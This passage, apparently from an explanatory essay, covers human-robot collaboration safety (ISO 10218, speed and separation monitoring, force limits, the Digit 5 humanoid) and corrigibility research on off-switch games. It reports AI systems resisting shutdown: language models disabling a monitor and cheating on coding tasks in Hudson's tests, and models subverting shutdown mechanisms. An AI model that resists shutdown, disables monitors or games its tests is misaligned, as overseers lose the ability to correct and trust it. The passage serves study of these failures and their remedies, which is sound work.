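The last column shows how much faster the robot could work if it reliably knew the person's next move. At 35 centimetres, it could work almost three times as fast. An engineer who refuses to rely on predictions gives up that speed.

Factories often use a simpler rule. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed when both are clear, slows in proportion to how far someone has moved into the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective field. If the fields ended at 0.35 and 1.35 metres, the robot would run at half speed when a person was 0.85 metres away.

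### Limiting the force of contact

Keeping a distance is impossible when a person and a robot handle the same part. Power and force limiting allows them to touch but restricts how hard the robot can hit. The limit depends on the part of the body, because a hand and a face tolerate different forces. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning* describes how to convert a limit on energy into one on speed. If the contact behaves like a spring with stiffness k, the fastest safe speed is

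v_max = F_max ÷ √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h

F_max is the largest permitted force, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. With a force limit of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, and effective masses of 4 kg for the robot and 1 kg for the body part (illustrative numbers, not the standard's limits), μ is 0.8 kg and the robot may move at up to 0.61 metres per second. Halving the permitted force halves this maximum speed.

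Whether the person can get away also matters. IBF Solutions distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot pushes a body part aside, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps the body part against something. A stopped arm may still hold the hand it has trapped, so ISO 10218 has a separate clause on moving a robot without drive power.

The standard also covers emergency stops, which a person triggers by pressing a button, and protective stops, which a safety device such as the laser scanner triggers automatically. A protective stop does not depend on the robot's decision, unlike the off switch in the off-switch game, which the robot could bypass if it estimated that the person was unreliable.

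A gentle robot arm can still be dangerous if it is carrying something sharp or hot. An arm that passes every force test when empty might still scald someone when it carries a mug of coffee. This is why ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" and allows engineers to validate only a particular application. The introduction to its standard contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues.

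### What the standard and EU law require

Neither part of ISO 10218 has a clause or annex whose heading mentions human intention or predicting what people will do, though the text under other headings may mention them. The nearest idea in the stated scope is misuse that a manufacturer or integrator can reasonably foresee. People make that judgement when they design the machine or installation, so it doesn't require the robot to model anyone's objective. The measures described above use distance, speed and force.

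Part 1 doesn't apply to robots made before its publication in February 2025. ISO standards are voluntary, although laws and contracts can refer to them. The European standards body CEN (2025) has adopted Part 2 as a European standard. Both parts are for workplaces closed to the public. They exclude medical and healthcare robots, household products, and service robots that the public can reach.

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 is binding law and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires machines that learn and act with some autonomy to stay within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. Where relevant, such machines must also respond to people appropriately and communicate to operators what they are about to do and why. No provision expressly requires a machine to model what the operator wants. Responding appropriately might require some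 inference in practice, but the regulation doesn't specify a method.

### A humanoid that sits down when people come near

Agility Robotics, an American company, unveiled a humanoid robot called Digit 5 in September 2026. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Agility explains this behaviour by saying that the robot continuously monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to a press release quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026). Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects.

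Agility's robot seems to be cautious without inferring intentions, because Agility says it detects people but doesn't mention it working out what they want. A person walking to the coffee machine and one coming to inspect the robot could both make it sit. Sitting makes sense because a legged robot has to keep its balance, so cutting its power could make it fall on someone. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), humanoids with legs are less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels. ISO 10218 also excludes the hazards of mobility when a robot is mounted on a mobile platform, so a walking robot raises problems the standard doesn't fully cover.

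Agility Robotics has a commercial reason to solve these problems. Earlier Digit models had to work behind barriers, and its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, has said that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls. Safety became a central concern when the company started selling its robots. Before that, according to its *Built for the Real World*, it was a small research team that built robots for its own use, far from the public.

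The company reports over 65,000 hours of operation, but it had only just unveiled Digit 5, so most of those hours must have come from earlier models that worked behind barriers. The figure is therefore little evidence of whether sitting down prevents injuries.

### Everywhere a person could be

Engineers can also protect a person by calculating every position that person could reach in a given time, an approach known as worst-case reachability. If someone can walk at up to 1 metre per second in any direction, after half a second they must be within half a metre of where they started. A robot that stays out of this growing circle can't hit them, whichever way they decide to go.

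The circle soon becomes too large to be useful. In the experiments by Fisac and colleagues, the quadcopter flew in a space 3.66 metres square. A person standing in the middle could reach any corner in 2.6 seconds. The quadcopter, at 0.25 metres per second, would need almost 15 seconds to cross the space and would have covered only 65 centimetres by the time the person's circle filled it. No route across is safe from every movement the person could make, and neither is hovering, because the person could walk into the robot. A planner required to have zero chance of collision would therefore have no acceptable plan.

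The arm on a bench avoids this problem because a stopped arm counts as safe, so its safety check only has to cover where the person could be by the time it has stopped. In the worked example, stopping takes 0.23 seconds, in which the person can move 18 centimetres. Speed and separation monitoring is therefore a kind of worst-case reachability analysis with a very short horizon. The arm still stops whenever somebody works close to it. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, criticise standard monitoring for causing unnecessary halts.

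Worst-case methods also depend on some assumptions about people. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes a top speed of 0.8 metres per second for the person, chosen because of the size of the workspace. If someone lunges at twice that speed, the 35-centimetre distance is too short, and the arm would need about 53 centimetres. However, anyone can check an assumption about top speed with a stopwatch.

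### Losing confidence when a person behaves unexpectedly

Fisac and colleagues offer a middle position. Their quadcopter uses a person's apparent destination to predict where they will walk, but it also keeps checking whether its predictions are accurate. The rationality coefficient β usually describes how reliably a person pursues an objective, but here it measures how much the robot should rely on its own model. A person who swerves may be rationally avoiding a puddle that the robot hasn't detected, and the robot can lower β without identifying the reason.

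After each step, it applies Bayes' rule to β:

new belief in β ∝ P(observed step | β, destination) × old belief in β

The noisy-choice formula gives the probability of the step by scoring each possible step on its length plus the distance that would remain to the destination. A high β therefore favours the most direct step, while a low β allows almost any direction.

Suppose a person starts 5 metres from a known destination and can take one-metre steps forwards, backwards, left or right. The robot initially assigns equal probability to β = 10 and β = 0.05. The person takes three steps forwards and then one to the left.

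| What the robot has seen | Belief that β is 10 | Predicted chance that the next step is to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| One step forwards | 0.79 | 5.2% |
| Two steps forwards | 0.94 | 1.6% |
| Three steps forwards | 0.98 | 0.4% |
| Three forwards, then one to the left | 0.001 | 24% |

A robot with a 1% limit on the chance of collision would not at first fly through the space to the person's left. It would do so after the person had taken three steps forwards, but not after the sudden step to the left. A robot with β fixed at 10 would estimate the chance of a step to the left at far below 1% every time, even just after the person had taken one.

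The real system tracks about ten values of β. Between observations, its belief drifts slowly back towards even odds, so old evidence gradually loses influence. It can also infer β and the destination together. If the person heads for a place that isn't on the robot's list, none of the listed destinations explains their steps well, so the belief shifts to lower values of β.

To predict several seconds ahead, the robot repeats the calculation from every place the person might have reached, which gives the probability that the person is in each part of the room at each moment. For its own movement, the robot uses a worst-case bound from an earlier method, FaSTrack. This method calculates a box around the planned position that is certain to contain the real quadcopter as long as wind and control errors stay within assumed limits. The planner adds up the probability that the person will be close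 enough to collide with any point in the box and rejects the position if the total exceeds 1%.

### How well the quadcopter did

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive robot with robots whose β was fixed at 10 or 0.05. They also flew a real quadcopter around a person, but only as a demonstration.

When people walked straight to a destination that the robot knew, all three methods were about equally safe and fast. When people had to walk around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot kept further away from them than the other two did and reached its goal sooner. When people walked to two known destinations and then to an unknown one, the adaptive robot was several seconds faster than the other two but kept a similar distance from people.

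Adapting β improved safety in one of three settings and never slowed the robot down much. The comparison leaves out how people respond to a robot, because the recorded walkers couldn't see it. Fisac and colleagues assume that people don't react, which they consider plausible for a small drone that has to keep out of the way. The researchers tracked the walkers with a motion-capture system about 235 times a second, and a robot outside the laboratory would have poorer measurements.

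The robot with β fixed at 0.05 also came closer to people near the spill than the adaptive one did, even though its predictions were always uncertain. One possible reason is that a very wide prediction puts little probability on any particular place. The flying area covers 13.4 square metres, and the robot has to keep out of a 0.3 by 0.3 metre square around the person. If the robot's model made every position equally likely, the chance of a collision at a given point would be 0.09 ÷ 13.4, or 0.7%. Ignoring the extra margin for flight errors, the robot could then pass the 1% test everywhere and fly too close to the person, whereas a worst-case planner with no information about the person's position would not move at all.

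The 1% figure also applies to each moment, not to a whole flight. To save time, the robot uses the highest probability of collision at any one moment as its estimate for the whole path. Ten independent moments with a 0.9% chance each would give an 8.6% chance of collision overall. This example exaggerates the error because the moments in a real flight are not independent. A person who is far away now will probably still be far away a moment later. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to catch rising risks in time. This will probably not satisfy an engineer who wants a certificate, because the guarantee depends on the same predictions whose reliability is in doubt.

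### Limits that follow measured movement

Later work updates the safety calculation during operation without guessing where the person is going. Parma and colleagues use a control barrier function, a rule that alters a robot's commands whenever they would take it out of a safe region. Their version uses the person's measured acceleration as well as their speed to predict how close the person and robot would come if the robot had to make its slowest possible stop. The robot therefore need not treat someone who is slowing down as though they will keep approaching at the same speed.

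They tested two versions on a real arm and in simulation against a standard industrial monitor. One followed the planned path with 63% less average error than the other and avoided excessive evasive movements. That figure only compares the two versions, so it doesn't show how many halts either prevented. A person's acceleration is easier to verify than their intention, but someone who is slowing down can still change their mind and lunge.

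*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones* uses learning to propose a robot cell's protective fields, but not to make the robot's moment-to-moment decisions. A camera system records where people stand and walk in the cell over time and uses the resulting map to propose new fields. An engineer can inspect the proposal before anyone relies on it. The robot then works with fixed boundaries and reacts to a worker's distance as before, even if the worker does something unusual.

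### Harms without contact

A care-home robot that fetches the wrong medicine can still keep the right distance from the patient and stay within every limit on speed and force. The mistake is about what the person wanted, so only the part of the robot that infers objectives could catch it. The mug arm can likewise carry coffee over a laptop at a safe speed. ISO 10218 also excludes healthcare robots, so a manufacturer can't cite the standard as evidence that the care-home robot is safe.

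Supporters of intention modelling can therefore accept everything the safety engineer wants and add a second layer. The upper layer infers the person's objective and decides what to do, how cautiously to do it and whether to ask. The lower layer measures distance and force and overrules the upper one when necessary:

actual speed = the smaller of the planned speed and the permitted speed

If the person is half a metre away and may approach at 0.8 metres per second, the lower layer limits the arm to 0.52 metres per second. The arm then moves at 0.52 if the upper layer is confident and plans a speed of 0.8, and at 0.2 if the upper layer is unsure and plans 0.2. A bad inference can still send the arm to the wrong place or the wrong bottle, but it can't make the arm move faster than the lower layer allows.

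The layers still affect each other. A planner that ignores the permitted speed will keep choosing routes close to people and spend much of its time waiting, which is a reason for it to consider the safety limits when choosing a path. The planner can also predict where people will go and stay out of their way. With those limits in place, a wrong prediction delays the robot but doesn't injure anyone.

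It is harder to decide whether inference should ever loosen the lower layer's limits. At half a metre, a robot that could be certain the person would stay still might safely move at 1.08 metres per second, about twice as fast as it could without that certainty. The strict version of the two-layer design doesn't allow this, so the robot can use its model of the person to become more cautious but never less. Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter doesn't follow this rule, since it passes closer to people as its confidence grows. It couldn't easily follow the rule, because it can't fall back on stopping as the arm can. A quadcopter hovering in the middle of a room is still in the way, and so is a car that stops on a motorway.

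## The case that uncertainty gives no lasting protection

A robot that decides whether to accept a stop command is less dependable than a protective stop, because its decision depends on what it believes at that moment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that their robot starts the off-switch game with some doubt about what the person wants, and the game ends after one decision. Sceptics point out that real robots keep learning, and that the people who program them make mistakes.

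### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the problem of "fully updated deference". A robot defers because the person's decision is evidence of what they want. The more the robot has already learned, the less it can learn from the decision, and once it has learned everything it expects to learn, it has no reason left to defer.

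The off-switch game shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the robot expects an action to be worth 1 to the person, with a standard deviation of 2. Each observation of the person gives it a measurement of the action's value, with noise that also has a standard deviation of 2. After n observations, the variance of its belief is 4 ÷ (n + 1). Suppose its best estimate stays at 1. The table gives its incentive to defer to a person who never errs and to one whose choices follow the noisy-choice formula with β = 1.

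| Observations | Standard deviation | Incentive with a rational person | Incentive with a noisy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.396 | 0.210 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.083 | −0.125 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.231 |
| 99 | 0.2 | almost 0 | −0.263 |

After a single observation, the robot has no incentive to defer to the noisy person. It considers a value of +2 about 7.4 times as likely as −2, and the person's odds of deciding correctly about an action with either value are also 7.4 to 1. The two odds also match for values of every other size, so deferring loses exactly as much value through the person's mistakes as it gains through their corrections. If the robot learns anything more, it overrides the person.

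If a robot has correctly learned what someone wants, it can stop asking without causing harm, and few people want to keep confirming the same preference. But a robot that has become confident of something false is dangerous. A comment published with Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022) imagines an AI that is convinced somebody loves vanilla ice cream. If that person asks for chocolate, the AI may decide that they are embarrassed by their plain tastes and bring vanilla anyway.

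Doubt that no evidence could resolve doesn't help either. A participant in the online discussion *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* acknowledges that uncertainty about the objective makes a difference only while the robot can still learn about it. After that, a robot that maximises expected reward plans for the average of its remaining hypotheses, as Ramachandran and Amir's theorem allows.

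### A robot that foresees its own learning

Yudkowsky's argument has a second step, which Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains with an example about paperclips. A robot believes that people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, and it is about to make something else when somebody reaches for the off switch. Suppose the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the robot guesses which product people want, the expected value is 0.5. If it lets itself be switched off, people will pursue what they want without its help, and that might be worth 0.6. With these values, the robot should accept being switched off.

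But the robot could refuse, keep studying people until it knows which product they want, and then make that product. If studying them lowers the payoff by 0.05, this plan is worth 0.95. A robot that can foresee its own learning therefore has a reason to resist now, while it is still uncertain. If people want neither product, the robot will still value this plan at 0.95, because its hypothesis space doesn't include what they want.

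Stuart Russell's main reply, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, is that a well-designed robot should never become certain of a badly wrong objective, because that can happen only if its designers gave the true one a prior probability of zero. He adds that people might object even to the robot continuing to observe, for instance if it is blocking a railway line. Unless the robot is certain that observing is harmless, it should let them decide about that too. He also argues that a robot whose learned objective was only 0.1% off would probably still serve people much better than they could serve themselves.

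Yudkowsky answers that a robot stops investigating when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also doubts that anyone can yet specify a learning rule that ends up close to what people want. Who is right depends on whether the robot can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell's replies are convincing if this can't happen, but if it can, uncertainty stops protecting people in the case where they need to intervene.

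Freedman and Gleave show a milder version of the same incentive in an off-switch game with 100 rounds. The robot can take action *a*, worth −1 to the person, or action *b*, worth 1, but doesn't know either value. In the first round it proposes *a* and the person tells it to shut down. It would comply if the game had only one round, but *b* might turn out to be useful in the remaining 99, so it stays on and proposes *b* next.

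Letting the person also say "wait" is a small change that fixes this. The robot can then infer from a shutdown command that none of its other actions is worth trying either, so it has no reason to stay on. Freedman and Gleave also note that the disobedient robots in their examples usually pause, gather information or act cautiously, and rarely carry out the action that the person rejected. The failures in these small games are therefore much less alarming than "disobedient" suggests, although none of the games includes a robot with a badly wrong hypothesis space.

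*The Veto Variable* identifies another reason for deference, which can remain even when a robot has no doubt about the objective. A robot that knows exactly what someone wants may still doubt its ability to deliver it, and it then benefits from oversight because people can catch its errors. Only an agent that is certain of both its goal and its competence has the incentive to evade oversight, and how many real systems fit that description is disputed.

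### A sign error in the reward function

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines programmer error rather than how much a robot learns. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The person knows θ, while the robot initially considers both values equally likely. In 10% of cases, the programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

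| | True value of the risky action | Value the faulty robot calculates |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| θ = 1 | −50 | 54 |

The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ, because both of its values are above 1. In half of the faulty cases, or 5% of all cases, the result is −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% of cases yield at most 2 each, which contributes at most 1.9 to the average, so people would be better off without this robot.

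Adding an off switch does not solve the problem. Suppose the person can order the robot to shut down after it has begun the risky action but before any harm occurs. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from continuing. It is still unsure about θ and still treats the order as evidence, but no possible value of θ makes shutting down the better choice. It can therefore only interpret the order as one of the random mistakes that people can make in its model.

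The mug arm would have the same problem if a programmer entered the laptop penalty of 5 as a bonus of 5. It would then prefer the short route whether or not the owner "minds", so even complete uncertainty about that would not change its choice.

Carey shows that hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders makes the game worth playing again. The person first orders the safe action, and a correct robot obeys, earning 1. A faulty robot starts the risky action, and the person shuts it down, earning 0, so the average is 0.9. However, the −2.5 returns if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome by a path on which nobody can shut it down.

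Engineers could try to remove the robot's incentive to avoid its shutdown switch. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly specified robot shut itself down, so it does no useful work. Carey also considers giving the robot exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. This works if avoiding the switch would reduce the robot's reward even slightly, but fails if avoidance brings a small benefit, such as spare parts from a dismantled switch.

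Defenders of the framework reply that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, and that its inventors never claimed it would survive errors like these. Both points are fair, but an off switch is supposed to work when other things have gone wrong. Russell's advice to start from a very broad prior would not correct the sign error, and Carey argues that reasoning over every possible objective is computationally intractable. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module, similar to a protective stop, whose code engineers can verify.

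### When the robot and the person see different things

The original theorem assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but keeps a perfectly rational person and a correctly programmed assistant. In its main example, which is about deleting files, the person knows whether their computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is the old or the new type. The four combinations are equally likely, and stopping the code is worth 0.

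| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person has to decide without knowing which type it is. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so they stop it. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so they allow it. Overall, always asking is worth 1.

The assistant does better by running old code immediately and asking only about new code. Old code is worth 1 on average. When the assistant asks, the person can infer that the code is new, so they allow it on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0. The average value of this plan is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0) ÷ 4, or 1.75. The best joint plan therefore has the assistant run old code without asking, even though the person never makes a mistake.

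Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, when the person can see only the first digit, the assistant always asks before running the code. When the person can see the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking and to ask only about the other. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3 because the pair can avoid the single worst combination and run the code in every other case. This works only if the person can infer the type of code from being asked.

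When both sides play optimally, more information or communication never lowers their expected payoff, but its effect on deference depends on who learns what. The assistant can always defer without lowering that payoff if it can tell the person everything it sees, and it never needs to defer if the person can tell it everything they see. For cases between these extremes, Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message takes the assistant from always deferring to almost never deferring.

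They also consider a person who ignores what the assistant's behaviour reveals. Extra information can lead this person to worse decisions, so the assistant may have an incentive to keep them less informed.

One objection is that the person benefits whenever the assistant bypasses them in these examples. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoffs may leave out some of what people care about, including whether they stay in control. They don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples, and their games last one round and assume that giving feedback doesn't lower the payoffs. Still, the result undermines a common assumption, because the assistant has the right objective and a rational person to ask, yet does better by sometimes bypassing them.

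### Should robots be obedient?

In the studies described so far, not deferring mostly looks like a failure. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, measured what people gain from it. In their simulations, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot may take a different one. Each action has ten features, and the person knows the weights that determine its reward. The robot has to infer them from the orders. The simulated people choose noisily, with a rationality coefficient of 0.5. (Milli and colleagues report this as β = 2, because in their notation a higher β means more random choices.)

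"Should Robots Be Obedient?" compares the reward a robot earns with what it would have earned by following every order. It proves that a robot that maximises expected reward under a correct posterior never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that the two are the same only if the person is perfectly rational. In the simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best. This is the loss of deference that Yudkowsky describes, but here people benefit from it. The benefit was eventually larger for less reliable people, though it took longer to appear because their orders were poorer evidence of what they wanted.

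These results assume that the robot's list of features is complete. When Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that mattered to the person, the robot obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient than the correct list did, and it still did better than a robot that followed every order. They conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

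The mug arm shows why a missing feature makes a robot disobedient. Suppose the arm can measure how long a route takes but has no feature for the laptop, and it assumes that nobody likes wasting time. The owner orders the long route. Under that assumption, no weight the arm could give to time would make the long route best, so it treats the order as a mistake, however often the owner repeats it, and takes the short route over the laptop.

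Their tests of a robot that uses only the maximum likelihood estimate complicate the case for keeping a full distribution. This estimate is the single objective that makes the person's orders most probable, with no prior. If any other kind of robot they considered would follow the first order it receives, this robot would too, whereas a fully Bayesian robot can disobey that order if its prior outweighs it. The maximum likelihood robot also behaves the same if its designers misjudge the person's rationality coefficient. For example, halving the assumed coefficient doubles every estimated weight, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

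Benavoli and colleagues' point-estimate robot never deferred, but it had learned from 30 choices and was deciding whether to ask about a new option. Milli and colleagues' robot had just received an order and had no other evidence. A robot with a point estimate can therefore obey early instructions yet have no reason to seek new ones.

Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should obey every order at first and keep obeying if its model can't account for them. Carey objects that an error elsewhere can defeat this check. Suppose a robot's software records a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. The person repeatedly orders the good action and the robot predicts every order correctly, so it passes the check. It then performs the bad action indefinitely, which means that it will never shut down if shutting down is the good action.

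### Giving the stop command strict priority

Several researchers conclude that obedience to a stop command should not depend on inference. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon explain why adding a reward for obeying is not enough. Suppose the robot earns 50 for obeying and up to 10 for each task it completes. With three tasks left, it can earn at most 30 by ignoring the command, so it obeys, but with six left it could earn 60 and may ignore the command. No finite bonus is large enough for an unlimited number of tasks. An infinite bonus also fails, because every permitted action then has the same infinite value and the robot cannot tell which is better.

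Their solution is a lexicographic ranking, in which the robot first compares actions by whether they comply with the person's instruction about shutting down, and compares their value for the task only if they tie. If the person hasn't asked for a shutdown, staying on ranks first, so the robot has no incentive to shut itself down. They recommend building this rule in and letting the robot learn only the actions' value for the task, because a robot that learned the rule from examples might learn it incompletely.

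The drawback is that the robot can never weigh the command against anything else, even if obeying would do harm. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon accept this for shutdown because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an aircraft's autopilot. A robot carrying a pan of hot oil needs similar preparation, since it can't safely go limp.

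They would also put "do not kill" at the top of the ranking. They say strict priority is much harder to apply to rules like this one, though not impossible if engineers can make sure the robot ends up in a safe state. A robot that applied the rule literally might refuse to drive out for coffee, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Small probabilities could also cause trouble for the shutdown rule. If a robot estimated a one in a billion chance that moving a towel would cover its stop button, strict priority might forbid it to move the towel.

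*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) applies strict priority to the partially observable game. It proposes five separate reward functions, some of which, including deference to people, rank above the task. It proves that the agent accepts correction in a single round even when it and the person see different things. For longer interactions, the paper proves a weaker guarantee that allows for some error in learning. It limits the probability of a safety violation, and the limit depends on how accurately the agent has learned each function and how well it plans.

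### Goals that accept updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to modify an existing goal so that the agent has no incentive to protect it from changes. The method doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about anything. In Hudson's example, an agent must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request on the way to its target, and it can detour to press a button that disables those requests.

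The transformation first lets the agent refuse updates without penalty. It then values every action as if the agent would refuse, and adds a small bonus for accepting. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 2, a shutdown request comes half the time, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
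| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |

The best action is now to go directly and accept a request if one comes. The agent also receives its reward as soon as it chooses an action and ignores later rewards, so it gains nothing by staying unchanged. Long-term consequences still count because the prediction that determines each action's value includes them. Hudson proves that, under stated conditions, the agent performs as well as the original until somebody sends an update.

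In his version of this grid, agents with the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while agents he trained by standard methods almost never did. He also described the transformed goal in the instructions to three language models. The models had coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the original goal and 1% with the transformed one. They still cheated in about 92% of cases.

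Hudson acknowledges that an agent that accepts correction may still do serious damage before anyone can send an update. His method also requires designers to specify the channels through which updates may come. Blocking those channels must make the agent at least slightly worse off, since otherwise it has no reason to leave them alone. The agent must also accurately predict the value of refusing correction, which is hard outside a small grid.

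### A kitchen robot today

Carey's sign error and Milli and colleagues' missing features are ordinary engineering faults, and either could affect a robot that unloads a dishwasher this year. It is just as common for the robot and its owner to know different things. The robot may see that a pan is hot, while only the owner knows that a guest is allergic to nuts. The robot can easily remove part of this problem by telling the owner what it sees. It may also ask fewer questions as it becomes confident, which is a problem if it has learned the wrong thing or the owner changes their mind.

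Yudkowsky's second step requires much more. The robot would have to foresee that it will learn more later, recognise that being switched off would prevent this, and be able to stop people from switching it off. An arm bolted to a worktop cannot stop them if its stop button simply cuts the motor's power. That button works even if every probability in the software is wrong, although the owner has to be there and notice the problem in time.

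However, a robot doesn't have to be very intelligent to avoid being switched off. The agents in Hudson's grid were simple learners, but they could avoid it because their world contained a button for disabling shutdown requests. A mobile kitchen robot could learn by trial and error to stay away from the person who usually stops it, even if it had no concept of being switched off.

Robots that use language models to plan may be able to resist shutdown more directly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* cites tests in which models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. If such a model can edit the software that handles a kitchen robot's stop command, the objection already applies to that robot. A stop circuit that the software can't access would prevent this.

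## Does it work when the true objective is not among the robot's hypotheses?

Russell replied to Yudkowsky that a robot can become certain of a badly wrong objective only if its designers gave the true one a prior probability of zero. Designers can easily do this by accident. Leaving a feature out of the reward function gives zero probability to every objective that depends on it, and nobody can list in advance everything people care about in their own homes. The robot's model is then misspecified, meaning that the true objective, or the way people actually choose, lies outside what the model allows.

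### The better of two bad explanations

Suppose the desk has a third route for the mug, round the back of the monitor. It takes much longer and has a cost of 6, whatever the person thinks about the laptop. The person is indifferent about the laptop but dislikes having hot coffee carried close to them. The short and long routes both pass their chair, so they guide the arm round the back. The arm has no feature for distance to the person, and its hypotheses cover only whether they mind about the laptop.

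Neither hypothesis explains this behaviour. With β = 1, someone who minds about the laptop would take the back route 0.66% of the time, and someone indifferent would take it 0.18%. But the first figure is 3.6 times the second, so Bayes' rule raises the probability that the person minds from 0.5 to 0.784. After three such demonstrations the probability is 0.980, the same as after three demonstrations of the long route.

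Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another. Its last step divides each score by the total, which removes any sign that all the scores were tiny. The arm now assigns 98% probability to a false hypothesis. The entropy of its posterior has fallen to 0.14 bits, so the arm won't act cautiously if it uses the posterior's spread to decide when to be careful.

More data of the same kind makes this worse. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that when the truth is not among the hypotheses, the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses closest to it. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of an observation's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis. For a person who always takes the back route, the divergence is 5.0 for "minds" and 6.3 for "indifferent". Both hypotheses are far from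 the truth, but "minds" is closer, so it ends up with all the probability. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the same result for a finite list of hypotheses like this one.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that checking and revising models is crucial to good statistical work but falls outside the theory of Bayesian confirmation. A statistician can plot the data and notice that the model is wrong, but a household robot needs its own way to check its model.

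### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

Bobu and colleagues built such a check by adapting the method Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter used to predict where people walk. Their robot infers the rationality coefficient β together with the objective, and a low β is a sign that no objective among its hypotheses explains what the person did.

Suppose the mug arm starts by assigning equal probability to β = 1 and β = 0, where 0 means the person picks one of the three routes at random.

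| Route shown three times | Belief that the person minds, β fixed at 1 | Belief that the person minds, β inferred | Belief that β is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 0.980 | 0.945 | 0.07 |
| Back route | 0.980 | 0.500 | above 0.999 |

The arm that infers β still learns from the long route, though a little more slowly. It correctly learns nothing about the laptop from the back route, and it detects from the sharp drop in β that its model has failed.

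Bobu and colleagues tried this with 12 people who guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf down to a table, past a laptop. The model's three features were the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from the laptop. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β.

When people had to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. The other two came too close to the laptop. When people had to keep the cup away from their own body, which the model had no feature for, the robot spread its belief almost evenly over all 19 combinations of weights and favoured the lowest values of β. Pooling the 12 demonstrations strengthened that result.

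Two further cases went less well. In one, people again kept the cup away from their body but started from a different position. Some of their paths also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and from any one of these the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. In the other, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot had a feature for this, but the best path under that feature drops the cup to the table at once, whereas most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore left several explanations plausible, although all 12 together led to the right one.

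### Pushes the robot can't explain

Inferring β and the objective together is too slow while the arm is moving, so for physical corrections Bobu and colleagues used a shortcut. The robot works out what a push did to its features, then finds the smallest push that would have done the same:

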